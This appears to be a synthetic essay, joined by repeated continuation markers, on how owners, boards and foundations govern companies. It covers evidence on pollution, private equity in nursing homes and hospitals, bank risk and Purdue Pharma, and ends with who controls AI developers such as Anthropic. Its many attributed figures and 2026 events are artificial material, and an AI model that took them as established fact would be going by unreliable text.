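Neckebrouck and Schulze counted a board as strong if it was larger, changed its members more often, and included independent directors and people who also served elsewhere. Owners choose whether to have such a board, and those who invite independent directors may already be more willing to listen. The results therefore do not prove that adding directors would change a stubborn owner's mind, but they are evidence against the view that a board must be useless when the owner makes the final decision.

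Investing more after a bad year can make a company safer or more dangerous. An owner-manager who cuts spending when profits fall may put off replacing worn valves, and a strong board could prevent that. But the theory behind the study also predicts that well-governed companies take more risk when they fall behind. A board that pushes the company to rush out a new product to catch up with a rival could endanger the public more than a cautious owner would.

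In large listed companies, independent directors seem to serve other investors well. Anderson and Reeb (2004), in *Board composition*, found that the most valuable family companies in the S&P 500 were those where independent directors balanced the family's directors. Small private companies in Norway showed the opposite pattern. Che and Langli (2015), in *Governance Structure and Firm Performance in Private Family Firms*, examined almost all of the country's private family-controlled companies over 11 years and found higher profits where more of the directors were relatives. Both results can hold because a listed company has many outside shareholders who need protection, while relatives on the board of a small private company are often protecting their own money.

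In the Norwegian companies, ownership mattered more than the make-up of the board. Profits were higher when the second-largest shareholder had a bigger stake, and the link was stronger if that shareholder was not a relative. Profits were also lower where the family held about 80% of the shares than where it held just over half or all of them. A family with 51% faces other owners with a lot to lose, and a family with 100% bears all the losses from its own mistakes. At 80%, the family can still take money at other shareholders' expense, and they have too little at stake to resist much. These are correlations, but they suggest that an owner-manager may need a second owner more than another adviser.

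### Foundations and the question of who checks them

A founder who distrusts her heirs can leave the company to an enterprise foundation, so that an owner's death or divorce cannot split up the shares. Steen Thomsen, a professor at Copenhagen Business School, reports in a post for ECGI that the Ramboll Foundation owns 97% of the Danish engineering company Ramboll and supports its long-term development for the benefit of the business, its employees and the places where it works. Thomsen also summarises a conference talk by the law professor Anne Sanders, who argues that such foundations can hold a company to its purpose for longer than any one person could, though they also have drawbacks.

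Thomsen and several co-authors have found that Danish companies owned by foundations tend to outlive others, change managers less often and borrow less, without clearly earning lower profits. Low debt probably helps a company survive a bad decade. But their form of ownership also directly explains part of their longer life. Many companies disappear because another company buys them, and this is almost impossible when the owner is a foundation that isn't allowed to sell. Founders also tend to give foundations companies that have already succeeded. As with the 10,000 firms, the survivors differ from other companies in more than their governance.

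A foundation also lacks most of what is supposed to make owners watchful. Its trustees control a fortune that is not theirs, so if the company loses half its value, the foundation has less to give away but the trustees' own savings are untouched. No shareholder can vote them out, and they often choose their own successors, much like the nonprofit boards that Karnofsky describes. In Denmark a public authority supervises enterprise foundations and can act if trustees break the law or ignore the founder's charter, but its role is not to judge whether they picked the right chief executive. The company's other shareholders can sell their shares, which may embarrass the trustees but cannot remove them. The same gap in oversight exists wherever a charity controls a company, including at the OpenAI Foundation.

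Trustees can still care about the company's success, for the sake of their reputation or the causes the foundation supports. A foundation with one very large company also has few distractions. Until the autumn of 2025, it was an open question at one of Europe's most valuable companies whether the foundation's trustees would act against a board that disappointed them.

### How the Novo Nordisk Foundation replaced a board

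The Novo Nordisk Foundation controls Novo Nordisk, which makes the weight-loss drug Wegovy. The foundation has more than 70% of the votes but only about a quarter of the shares, according to Particle.news' *Novo Nordisk Foundation Forces Board Overhaul, Proposes Ex-CEO as Interim Chair*. It can therefore choose the shareholder-elected directors on its own, although other investors bear most of any loss.

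Sales of Wegovy had slowed by the summer of 2025, and in August Mike Doustdar replaced Lars Fruergaard Jørgensen as chief executive. Fortune (2025) reports that Lars Rebien Sørensen joined the company's board as an observer at about the same time. Sørensen had run Novo Nordisk from 2000 to 2016 and now chaired the foundation.

The foundation and the board then could not agree on how much to change the board's membership. The directors wanted to add a few people with new skills and keep most of the existing members, as their statement in Pharmaceutical Executive (2025) explains, while the foundation wanted a much larger change. Because the foundation had most of the votes, on October 21 the directors announced a special shareholders' meeting to let it elect a new board.

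Chair Helge Lund, the vice chair and all five other independent directors chose not to stand again, according to Nordic Life Science's *Novo Nordisk Board Members leave* (2025). Five of the twelve directors stayed. Four of them represented employees, and the fifth, Kasim Kutay, was chief executive of Novo Holdings, which manages the foundation's investments. The Novo Nordisk Foundation (2025) proposed Sørensen as the new chair, and shareholders elected him and several other new directors on November 14 (Novo Nordisk, 2025). Someone with nearly 20 years in the business told Fortune that they could not recall so large a shake-up at once, especially at a company of that size.

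This is a clear case of an owner acting as the third line of defence. The foundation judged that the board had failed, had the votes to replace it, and did so 24 days after the dispute became public. This shows that a foundation need not be a passive owner. The foundation also had advantages that few shareholders have. Its chair had run the company for 16 years and had been sitting in on board meetings, so he did not depend on managers to tell him how a drug company works. But the foundation was alarmed by a commercial setback, which would have given most owners a reason to respond. The episode does not show what the trustees would do about a danger that threatened patients but not profits.

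The change also weakened the separation between the owner and the board. Deccan Herald noted that Sørensen did not count as an independent director. If the new board makes a serious mistake, the foundation will have to judge a board chaired by one of its own leaders. Sørensen handed over the chair of Novo Holdings to Lars Green, but Green also sits on the foundation's board, according to Novo Holdings. Sørensen is meant to lead Novo Nordisk's board for only two to three years, which limits the problem if the foundation keeps to that plan.

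The company's leadership has continued to change. In September 2026, *Novo Nordisk Announces Two R&D Leadership Changes* (Robinson, 2026) reported that Andrea Haegebarth would join as head of global research and that Jacob Petersen would take charge of finding research partners and projects outside the company. The finance chief, Karsten Munk Knudsen, is leaving and will run another large Danish foundation, the Lundbeck Foundation, from January 2027, according to B.T.'s *Afgående Novo-direktør skal lede Lundbeckfonden* (2026). New leaders are a sign that an owner can impose change, but they do not show that the company makes better decisions than it did under Lund. Drug research takes so long that a fair judgment may be years away.

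The departures also show how small the circle of Danish foundation owners is. In October, Jæger (2026) reported in *Tidligere Novo-direktør lander ny post* that Jørgensen, whom Novo Nordisk replaced in 2025, is due to become chair of the drug company Lundbeck. Knudsen will lead the Lundbeck Foundation, a major owner of that company. Green was already on Lundbeck's board when he became chair of Novo Holdings. People with this much experience may be better at judging a drug company than most investors. They may also hesitate to criticise former colleagues, and the foundations have no outside owners to insist that they speak up.

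### What other companies could copy

Like a family, a foundation can be a patient owner, and so can a founder whose special shares protect her from a takeover. An owner who stays for 40 years would collect all the savings from the new valves that a buyout fund might refuse to buy. But patience gives owners no reason to prevent harm that falls on other people. A family can profit from a harmful product for years, as the family that owned Purdue Pharma did from opioids.

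When the owner and the manager are different people, the owner can judge the manager's work. The Danish successions suggest that a family loses little by hiring a manager and remaining on the board. The case for separating the roles is hardest to make for founders, because their companies do so well while they are in charge. Yet in Villalonga and Amit's data, companies whose founder had moved up to chair and hired a chief executive were worth almost as much as those whose founder still ran them, and the difference could easily be due to chance. This weakens the claim that a company must leave all the power with its founder to keep what makes it valuable. It doesn't prove that any founder could step back safely, because those who do so at the right moment may be unusual people.

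A succession rule works only if it can lead to a choice the owners don't want. A family council that may consider anyone, but has never passed over an eldest son, has the same effect as a rule that the eldest son inherits. A better rule would name the people who choose, require them to consider outsiders, and let them remove an heir who turns out badly. Owners also need such a rule for their own succession. A family can write one for its chief executives and still leave most of the votes to a grandchild who knows nothing about the business. Similarly, a foundation can replace a company's whole board in 24 days even if no one can replace its own trustees.

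## Whether stronger owners reduce harm to outsiders

In theory, owners will prevent the harms they expect to pay for, and other harms only if they care about the people at risk. Researchers have tested parts of this theory on chemical plants, gas wells, nursing homes, hospitals and banks. No kind of owner protects outsiders in every setting. Private equity funds, for example, seem to have made workplaces safer and nursing homes deadlier. How much owners expected to pay for each harm explains much of the difference, though some findings do not fit the theory.

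### When the law makes owners less liable

A good test would change how much owners must pay for harm while keeping the owners the same. The US Supreme Court's 1998 decision in *United States v. Bestfoods* came close to creating one. Under a 1980 law known as Superfund, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can make the "owners or operators" of a contaminated site pay to clean it up. Many sites belong to subsidiaries, which may go bankrupt before they pay. Before the decision, federal courts in some regions held a parent company liable if it controlled the subsidiary, or even if it merely could have done so. Courts in other regions held the parent liable only in unusual cases such as fraud. The decision set a narrow rule for the whole country, so parents gained protection in the first group of regions while little changed in the second.

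Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, compared plants in the two groups between 1994 and 2003, using data on 6,953 parent companies with about three plants each. They compared plants that had the same parent or used the same chemicals, so a company's general troubles or a chemical's falling use could not explain the results. Over the five years after the ruling, plants whose parents had gained protection put about 5–9% more toxic waste into the ground than the others. These plants also made 15–17% fewer changes to their production processes to reduce pollution, such as modifying equipment. Output and employment hardly changed, so the extra waste did not come from making more goods.

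Most of the increase came from subsidiaries in poor financial health. The theory predicts this, because a parent's protection matters only when the subsidiary cannot pay. Much of the increase also came from subsidiaries whose parents were close to financial distress. Investors seem to have understood the decision's value, since shares in the most exposed parents rose by about 1% around the time the court heard the case. The effect on pollution was modest, perhaps because a separate law still regulated waste at working plants.

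The ruling also affects how closely a parent company will want to oversee a subsidiary. A parent can choose the directors, approve the budget and set general policies without becoming liable for a clean-up, but it may have to pay if its own employee takes charge of the plant's waste. An owner that wants to limit its liability therefore has a reason to stay out of the subsidiary's hazardous work.

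Lenders respond to liability too. A 1996 law reduced their risk of having to clean up property that borrowers had pledged as security. Bellon reports in *Fresh Start or Fresh Water* that companies whose lenders gained this protection polluted more and cut their investment in pollution control by 14.7%. Before the law, the possibility of sharing cleanup costs had apparently led lenders to restrain their borrowers.

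### Private equity and toxic chemicals in gas wells

If liability motivates owners, a strong owner should make a company cleaner where pollution is expensive and dirtier where it is cheap. Bellon (2022), in *Does Private Equity Ownership Make Firms Cleaner?*, tested this on 166,279 American oil and gas wells fracked between 2010 and 2021. Fracking forces water and chemicals, some of them toxic, into rock at high pressure to release oil or gas. Because one company often drills in several places, Bellon could compare its wells under different rules in the same year. This reduces the usual worry that private equity funds choose unusual companies to buy.

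| Where private equity-backed companies drilled | Estimated change in their use of toxic chemicals |
|---|---|
| States with above-median enforcement risk | 24.8% less |
| States where most voters supported the Democratic Party | 52.2% less |
| Federal and Native American land, while new federal rules looked unlikely | 39.9% more |

The last row is the most informative because it reflects a change in how likely companies thought regulation was. In 2015 the Obama administration issued strict rules for fracking on federal and Native American land. A judge blocked them in 2016, and the Trump administration withdrew them in 2017. In 2018 activists and the state of California challenged the withdrawal, which made regulation more likely again. While regulation looked less likely, private equity-backed companies used more toxic chemicals on this land than at their wells in places where the outlook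 had not changed. The rules had never taken effect, so the companies seem to have been reacting to what pollution might cost them later.

Bellon also separated the effect of private equity funding from the effect of control. Under a DrillCo contract, a private equity firm pays for wells in return for part of their income but has no control over the company's management. Companies with these contracts did not use fewer toxic chemicals in states with strict enforcement, even though the investor would share in the losses.

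The first two rows are weaker evidence than the third because states that vote Democratic differ from others in more than their environmental enforcement. The published version of *Does Private Equity Ownership Make Firms Cleaner?* also limits the finding to buyouts of companies that were already private, so it provides little evidence about what happens when a fund takes over a listed company.

### Greenhouse gases at listed and private companies

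Greenhouse gas emissions are a good test of whether some owners limit harm even without liability, because people who suffer from climate change can rarely make a particular company compensate them. Hart and Zingales predicted that scattered shareholders would feel little responsibility for the harm their company does, and that a small group of private owners would feel more.

Shive and Forster (2019), in *Corporate governance and pollution externalities of public and private firms*, used EPA records for 2007 to 2016 to compare listed American companies with independent private companies and with companies owned by private equity firms. After allowing for industry, state, size and debt, they found that a typical independent company emitted 33% less than a listed one. Among the heaviest emitters, the gap was 72%. Companies owned by private equity firms did not clearly differ from listed ones,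 but they made up only 2.3% of the companies with emissions data. Shive and Forster point out that this result does not support the idea that concentrated power by itself reduces pollution.

Many of the independent companies in Shive and Forster's data had no committed private owners. The most common kind of private energy company was a cooperative, which belongs to its customers and shares out its profits according to how much energy each one uses. A customer-owner who wants cheap and reliable power has different aims from an investor who wants the highest return. Shive and Forster could not separate cooperatives from family businesses and other independent companies, so their result does not show that a wealthy family with every vote would pollute less.

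The gap also depends on what the researchers adjust for. In the raw figures, independent companies emitted more per dollar of revenue than listed ones, partly because more of them were in dirty industries. Among electric utilities, adjusting for the age of the generators removed about half of the remaining difference. Owners may choose to keep older generators to save money, or the company may simply have inherited them.

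Independent companies also faced fewer EPA enforcement actions. When Shive and Forster matched each private company with a similar listed one, the difference remained clear only for the most serious cases, those that went to court.

Some shareholders of listed companies may also restrain emissions. A rise of ten percentage points in mutual funds' stake was associated with about 10.5% lower emissions. The funds may have pressed managers to cut emissions, or they may just have chosen to invest in cleaner companies. Emissions were no lower where the chief executive also chaired the board, which counts against the theory that one powerful person will feel more responsible.

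### Families and their neighbours

A family that lives near its factory may breathe the pollution and hear about it from neighbours. *Socioemotional Wealth and Corporate Responses to Institutional Pressures* (Berrone, Cruz and colleagues, 2010) compared 194 listed American companies that had to report toxic releases between 1998 and 2002. Family companies had better environmental records, particularly at the local level, whether or not a family member was chief executive. Among the other companies, those whose chief executives owned shares had worse records, so owning shares does not seem to be enough to make managers careful with other people's health.

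Luis Gomez-Mejia, one of the researchers, said in Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Unsoiled Reputations* that the public has to be able to see who is responsible: "The more anonymous it becomes, the more they can hide." The study counted 101 of the companies as family firms, but a family needed only 5% of the votes to qualify. Many of these families could not have elected a board alone, so the results may reflect a family's presence more than its control.

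Families seem to care about more than the places where they live. In *Family Ownership and Carbon Emissions*, Borsuk, Eugster and colleagues (2023) studied 6,610 listed companies in more than 40 countries from 2010 to 2019 and found that family firms emitted less carbon per dollar of revenue than other firms. The difference appeared mainly after the Paris Agreement of 2015, in which governments agreed to limit global warming. Before then, emissions at family firms and other firms had followed similar trends.

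Families who plan to keep a company for decades may have cut emissions because they expected governments to make carbon expensive, so the cuts would save money. They may also have become more worried about the climate. Reputation seems less likely to be the whole explanation. Families trying to improve their image would presumably have advertised the cuts, but family firms made fewer public promises to cut emissions and got lower environmental scores from a ratings provider.

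Few companies changed from family to non-family ownership, so Borsuk and colleagues could not follow many through the change. They found much the same result when they matched similar companies and tried other statistical methods, but some unmeasured difference between family and other companies could still explain it.

A family's concern may also be selective. In *Are Family Firms Really More Socially Responsible?*, Cruz, Larraza‐Kintana and colleagues (2014) argue that family firms do better on matters affecting people outside the company and worse on those affecting people inside it. A family firm might, for example, avoid polluting the local river but refuse its employees a say in how the company is run.

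### Pension funds with views about the climate

Investors can also bring their own values to a company they do not control. Kahn, Matsusaka and Shu (2023), in *Divestment and Engagement*, followed 685 listed companies and 24 large American public pension funds from 2010 to 2021. They classed a fund as green if Democrats controlled it. When green funds' combined stake in a company rose by one percentage point, emissions at its plants fell by about 3% over four years. When other pension funds bought more shares, emissions did not fall.

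Green funds might have bought shares in companies that were about to become cleaner. To test this, Kahn and colleagues looked at changes in the funds that had nothing to do with the companies. Sometimes an election moved a fund from one party's control to the other's. At other times, a fund's property or private investments rose in value, and it bought more listed shares to restore its planned mix. Emissions fell after these changes too, so the funds probably did influence the companies.

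The political views of the people in charge of pension funds seem to have mattered more than how widely the funds invested. Large pension funds are often called universal owners because they hold shares across nearly the whole market. In theory, this gives them a financial reason to limit pollution, since damage from one company can lower the value of their other shares. CalPERS, the largest fund in the study, owned shares in 3,505 companies at the end of 2020. Funds under Republican control also held wide portfolios, but they had no such effect on pollution.

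Most of the influence seems to have come from funds known for pressing managers directly. The green funds among them were somewhat more likely to vote against directors. Funds would have lost that influence if they had sold their shares.

The companies cut emissions mainly by producing less at their dirtiest plants, and Kahn and colleagues found no increase in patents for green technology. If a rival's coal plant replaced the lost electricity, total emissions may have fallen by less than 3%, or not at all. The trustees also had little of their own money at stake, whereas a founder with most of her wealth in a company would be giving up her own money if she accepted a lower profit for the sake of the climate.

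### Workers after a change of owner

How companies treat employees and patients is useful evidence, because these groups often cannot judge a danger or bargain over it. They are not strictly outsiders, though, since they deal with the company.

*Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2020) studied buyouts of listed American companies between 1997 and 2007, using injury records for individual workplaces. After a buyout, yearly injuries fell by 0.74 to 1.00 per 100 employees, or about 11–15%, compared with similar workplaces in the same industry. The fall began in the second year after the buyout and lasted at least until the fourth.

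The drop in injuries after buyouts is hard to explain by owners hiding injuries or closing the most dangerous workplaces. Government inspectors who arrived without warning found violations less often after a buyout, and most of the job losses were in workplaces that had been fairly safe. Executives told the researchers that they had collected more information about safety and simplified the way people worked. As with pollution, owners had a financial reason to improve. Violations bring fines, and companies whose injury rates fell more were more likely to return to the stock market, usually the most profitable way for a fund to sell.

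Buyout funds are well placed to reduce injuries, because injuries happen often enough for managers to count and many of the costs arrive before the fund sells. Cohn and colleagues found larger safety improvements at companies that had shown signs of pressure for quick results while listed, so the change of owner may have let managers plan further ahead. The improvement seemed smaller after buyouts with more debt, though the researchers had debt figures for only some of the deals. It was also unrelated to whether the fund replaced the chair or added its own people to the board, so closer supervision within the company may have mattered more than anything the directors did.

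Gilje and Wittry (2022), in *Is Public Equity Deadly?*, found that coal mines became less safe when they passed from private owners to listed companies, mainly at the mines where productivity rose most. Safety declined more where the previous owner had strong local ties. That fits the idea that some owners protect people they know, although local owners may also hear about dangers sooner.

The two researchers explain in a summary on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance that the added danger came mainly from rarer kinds of accident. A mine can therefore become more dangerous for years while its accident record stays good. An owner who watches only the number of injuries will miss this, and an owner who plans to sell may gain from it.

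### Patients in nursing homes and hospitals

Nursing homes show what can happen when an owner strongly wants profit and customers cannot judge what they are buying. *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2021) covers about 12,400 for-profit American homes between 2000 and 2017, including 1,674 that private equity firms bought. It follows 4.2 million short-stay patients on Medicare, the government health insurance mainly for older people, and counts deaths during the stay and the 90 days after it.

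A simple comparison found that deaths rose by about 2% after private equity firms bought nursing homes. This probably understates the harm, because the homes began to admit healthier patients. To correct for this, Gupta and colleagues used the fact that people tend to choose a home nearby. People who lived closer to a private equity-owned home were more likely to go there, but were no more or less ill on the available measures. The researchers estimated that going to a private equity-owned home raised the risk of death by 11%.

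Changes in staffing help to explain this. Nursing assistants, who help patients move and prevent infections by keeping them clean, spent 3% less time with each patient. The homes hired more registered nurses, who do more of the medical work, and care for the sickest patients seems not to have worsened. Most of the added deaths were among lower-risk patients, who may depend more on ordinary attention. The homes' interest payments more than tripled, but their reported profits did not change.

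Competition gave nursing homes little reason to avoid worse care. Government programmes provided about three-quarters of the average home's revenue, and earlier research had found that families hardly responded to published quality ratings. Lawsuits deter owners only if families can prove their cases often enough. Suppose an owner's staff cuts save $600,000 and cause one more death each year, for which a court would award $2 million. If families prove the cause in one case in ten, the owner expects to pay $200,000 and still gains $400,000. If they prove it in half of the cases, the owner expects to pay $1 million, so keeping the staff is more profitable.

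The funds chose larger homes in urban areas, so the 11% figure may not apply to homes they did not buy. Some patients also seem to have benefited slightly. Gupta and colleagues cite another study in which staffing rose after buyouts in competitive markets and fell where homes had few competitors. Families who can easily choose another home may be able to penalize owners for some of the harm that courts do not punish.

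Hospitals fit the theory less well. Medicare cuts a hospital's payments if too many patients suffer certain preventable complications, so if owners prevented every harm that cost them money, these complications should fall after private equity buys a hospital. In *Changes in Hospital Adverse Events and Patient Outcomes Associated With Private Equity*, Kannan, Bruch and Song (2023) compared 51 hospitals bought by private equity with 259 similar hospitals that were not. Such complications rose by 25.4% at the acquired hospitals relative to the others. Infections from tubes in large veins rose by 37.7%, even though the acquired hospitals inserted 16% fewer tubes.

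Perhaps the penalty was too small. The 25.4% rise in complications meant only 4.6 more for every 10,000 hospital stays, while the savings from cutting staff could be very large. Miller's *Deaths Rose in Emergency Rooms After Hospitals Were Acquired by Private Equity* describes a later study by the same group and others. Hospital-wide salary spending fell by 16.6% relative to other hospitals, and emergency departments had seven more deaths for every 10,000 visits, a rise of 13%. The researchers think the staff cuts probably caused the increase in deaths, though their comparison cannot prove it.

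Other results are more favourable to private equity. *Association Between Hospital Private Equity Acquisition and Outcomes of Acute Medical Conditions* covered more than 21 million Medicare patients and found that the death rate within 30 days of a heart attack was 1.4 percentage points lower after a private equity purchase, with no clear change for the four other conditions. Kannan and colleagues suggest that the hospitals may have treated healthier heart patients. In their own study, deaths in hospital fell slightly, but the difference had disappeared by 30 days after discharge. *Private Equity Acquisition in Primary Care and Avoidable Hospitalizations* reports that emergency visits fell by 1.4% after private equity firms bought doctors' practices, while preventable hospital admissions did not change.

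An owner can also improve a hospital's figures by treating fewer people who are poor or seriously ill. *The Impact of Private Equity Hospital Acquisitions on Maternal Health* (Jiao, 2025) found that after private equity bought hospitals, their share of births covered by Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, fell by 12%. Any harm to women who had to go elsewhere would not appear in the hospital's records.

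### Banks that take more risk for their shareholders

A bank's controlling shareholder may want to take more risk than its managers do. Suppose a bank has $100 billion of assets. Shareholders supplied $5 billion of this, and depositors and lenders supplied the rest. The bank can make a bet with an equal chance of gaining $6 billion or losing $10 billion, which loses $2 billion on average. Shareholders gain $6 billion if the bet succeeds but lose only their $5 billion if it fails, so on average they gain $500 million. Depositors, or the government that insures them, bear the other $5 billion of the loss. A chief executive may refuse the bet because she would lose her job if the bank failed, which gives a controlling shareholder a reason to replace her.

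Luc Laeven and Ross Levine (2009) compared banks around the world and found that those with more powerful shareholders took more risk. The effect of regulation also depended on who owned the bank, so the same rule could be associated with less risk at a bank with scattered shareholders and more risk at one with a dominant owner. Investors who like risk may buy large stakes in banks that are already risky. Laeven and Levine tried to account for this, but ownership was not randomly assigned, so it may still explain part of the result.

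Andrea Beltratti and René Stulz (2012) studied large banks during the financial crisis that began in 2007. Banks with more shareholder-friendly boards, by the usual measures of good governance, had worse share returns. Shareholders had their own money at stake, but that did not keep these banks safe. They may have got the risks they wanted and been unlucky, or they may have misjudged the danger.

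Peter Koudijs, Laura Salisbury and Gurpal Sran (2021) studied how banks were affected by new laws in nineteenth-century New England that protected a married woman's property from her husband's creditors. If his bank failed, a banker who married after the change could keep more of his household's wealth than one who had married before it. Banks whose managers had the new protection borrowed more against their capital, broke lending rules more often and lost more in the depression of the 1870s. The effect was strongest among bankers with rich wives.

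Something similar happened at the chemical plants after *Bestfoods*, a century later and in a very different industry. In both cases, people who already controlled a business became less careful when the law let them keep more of their money. Bankers who married at different times may also have differed in other ways, but the effect was larger among those with rich wives, which suggests that the money they could now protect made the difference.

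### Purdue Pharma and the value of a family's name

Reeb argued that a family has to behave well because everyone knows whom to blame and the family cannot easily move its wealth elsewhere. Purdue Pharma, which made the opioid painkiller OxyContin, is a severe test of that argument. Members of the Sackler family owned the company, and several sat on its board. They had the votes to change its course, and because it was private, no outside shareholders were demanding quick results.

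In 2007, a Purdue Pharma affiliate and three executives pleaded guilty to federal charges over misleading claims about how addictive OxyContin was. Purdue itself pleaded guilty to further crimes in 2020, for conduct that continued after the first case. By then, opioid addiction had killed a great many Americans, though other companies' drugs and illegal opioids also played a large part. Members of the Sackler family, which owned Purdue, have denied wrongdoing.

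The Sacklers' name gave outsiders less protection than the theory suggests. Museums and universities displayed it in recognition of the family's gifts, but the company did not use it. For years many people knew the Sacklers as patrons of the arts and did not connect them with OxyContin. Several museums took the name down after journalists and protesters made the connection, but by then the drug had been on sale for more than twenty years.

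Purdue paid the family that owned it large sums before filing for bankruptcy in 2019, and money that has left a company is harder for its victims to recover. A proposed settlement would have protected the family from further lawsuits in return for a contribution to the victims' compensation. The Supreme Court rejected the settlement in 2024 because it would have bound people who had not agreed to it, and the family later agreed to pay more. The prospect of such payments had not stopped the harm while it was happening.

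Family firms may well pollute less on average, and one company's conduct cannot disprove a comparison of thousands. But the average is a poor guide to total harm when a few companies can cause most of it. If a hundred family firms each spill slightly less waste and one sells a drug that contributes to mass addiction, the public may still be worse off.

### How far liability and concern explain the results

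Anyone can make the theory fit a result afterwards by inferring from the amount of harm a company did whether its owners expected to pay for it or cared about it. The theory is more convincing when researchers measure liability or concern separately from the harm. Akey and Appel did this with a court ruling, Bellon with the prospects for regulation, and Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran with marriage laws. They all found that people in control were less careful when they had less to lose. This is good evidence that liability matters, even if it does not explain every case.

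The evidence that owners reduce harm because they care about outsiders is weaker. The best test comes from Kahn and colleagues, who identified green funds by their politics rather than by what the companies later did. In the studies of families and local owners, it is hard to tell whether the owners acted out of kindness or because they feared a damaged reputation or a future carbon tax. The motive may not matter to the public in a good year, but it matters a great deal when protecting people becomes expensive, because an owner who acted only to avoid a fine will stop when the precaution costs more than the fine.

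Strong owners are therefore most useful where a government already knows what it wants to prevent and can penalize companies for it. Their control then helps make the company comply, as it seems to have done at the wells in strict states. Without such a rule, the same control can make a company more harmful. Bellon concludes that public debate should focus less on whether to allow buyouts and more on whether the law protects the people they affect. Gupta and colleagues likewise expect private equity-owned nursing homes to behave differently if payments rewarded better results for patients, although they also estimate that restricting buyouts would save lives in the short run.

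Higher penalties will still do little about a danger that owners do not recognise. A fund can count injured workers and estimate next year's fines, but some dangers are harder to foresee. Bank shareholders before 2007 had a great deal of their own money at risk, and many lost it because they had not seen the crisis coming.

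## Who holds the votes at AI developers

An owner who recognises a danger can act on it only with enough votes to replace the directors. At most of the leading AI developers, very few people have that many. Microsoft's shareholders could vote out its board if enough of them agreed, but elsewhere the decision belongs to founders, or to a trust or foundation whose members no shareholder elects. This was the position in December 2026:

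| Developer | Who can replace the directors | Closest kind of owner |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A trust chooses four of seven, and the founders choose the other three | Enterprise foundation and founders with special shares |
| OpenAI | The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation | Enterprise foundation |
| Alphabet (Google) | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, if they vote together | Founders with special shares |
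| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | Founder with special shares |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Elon Musk | Founder with special shares |
| Microsoft | A majority of its many shareholders | Dispersed shareholders |
| DeepSeek | Its founder, Liang Wenfeng | Founder who owns most of the company |

### The founders' share at Anthropic

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, became a listed company on November 19, 2026. It sold shares to the public at $83 each and more shares privately to seven technology companies. The two sales raised nearly $120 billion, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), which is based on the final prospectus. Few of the buyers gained any real say in the company. Anthropic has five classes of shares, described on the cover of its preliminary prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

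| Class | Main holders | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other ordinary shareholders | Yes | 49.9% of the general vote between them |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, except where the law requires them |
| F | A company that the founders own (one share) | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | No | Elects and removes four of the seven directors |
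| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | Certain limited matters only |

The general vote covers most shareholder matters, including the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose. Seven co-founders control the Class F share, including the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president. They decide by majority, so any four of them can direct its votes, as Wise (2026) notes in *Anthropic IPO Live*. Benjamin Mann, often called a co-founder, is not one of the seven.

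If the founders cannot reach a majority, the Class F votes are split the same way as the Class A votes. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, adds that the share disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have belonged to the founders' company for 90 days.

Each of the seven founders also owns about 240 million Class A shares. Together they owned roughly 10% of the company when Anthropic filed its plans, since 846.8 million shares were then about 5% of it. They will keep their majority however many Class A shares Anthropic sells, unlike the founders in the earlier two-class example.

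The founders' votes also don't depend on how much money they have in the company. At the closing price on November 20, each founder's shares were worth about $21 billion. All seven have pledged to give away 80% of their holdings, which would leave each with about $4 billion and the same vote as before. They would then lose less if the company failed, but also gain less from a profitable product that harmed other people.

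Investors have often accepted terms like these. Lichtenberg cites the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the US in 2025 had more than one class of shares. Since 1980, technology companies with several classes have beaten comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with one class have trailed by 2.4 points. This does not prove that founder control helps investors, because the most promising companies can demand the most generous terms and might have done just as well with equal votes.

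### The trust's majority on the board

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the trust as an independent body of five people with no financial interest in the company. The trust was meant to gain the right to choose more directors over time, and since February 2026 it has been able to elect four of the seven directors. The founders therefore cannot choose most of the board, even though they win every general vote on which they agree.

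The trustees of Anthropic's trust resemble those of a Danish enterprise foundation. They choose their own successors by majority vote, serve one-year terms that they can renew without limit, and answer to no shareholder. But a foundation such as Novo Nordisk's owns a large part of its company and receives dividends, whereas Anthropic's trust has no claim on profits. It would lose no money if the share price collapsed, which frees the trustees to put safety ahead of profit but gives them no financial reason to notice bad management.

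In October 2026 Anthropic's trustees were the national security expert Richard Fontaine, the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke, the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs, and Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The fifth seat was empty. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left that seat in August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. A trustee who may later want a job at the company has a reason to stay on good terms with its managers.

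The founders also helped choose the first trustees, which could make the trustees either more faithful to the company's purpose or less independent. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Kevin Frazier, a law professor, who calls the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals."

A trust with the right to elect a majority of the board may still not have a majority in place. In early October 2026, one of the trust's four board seats was still empty after Jay Kreps resigned in May. The trust's three directors therefore sat with three elected by shareholders, and the charter then in force usually let the chief executive break a tie, as loops (2026) explains in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. Zinner adds that the new terms require an additional approval for one of the trust's four seats. Without that approval, the trust would be sure of only three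 seats.

Anthropic's managers also have some influence over the appointment of trustees. Because the trust elects most directors, Nasdaq counts Anthropic as a "controlled company", which exempts it from some of the exchange's independence rules. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, the company's president, on the board's nominating and governance committee. The trustees must notify that committee before they appoint a new trustee, so she learns who may join the body meant to check her. The committee is entitled only to this notice, and the trustees still make the decision.

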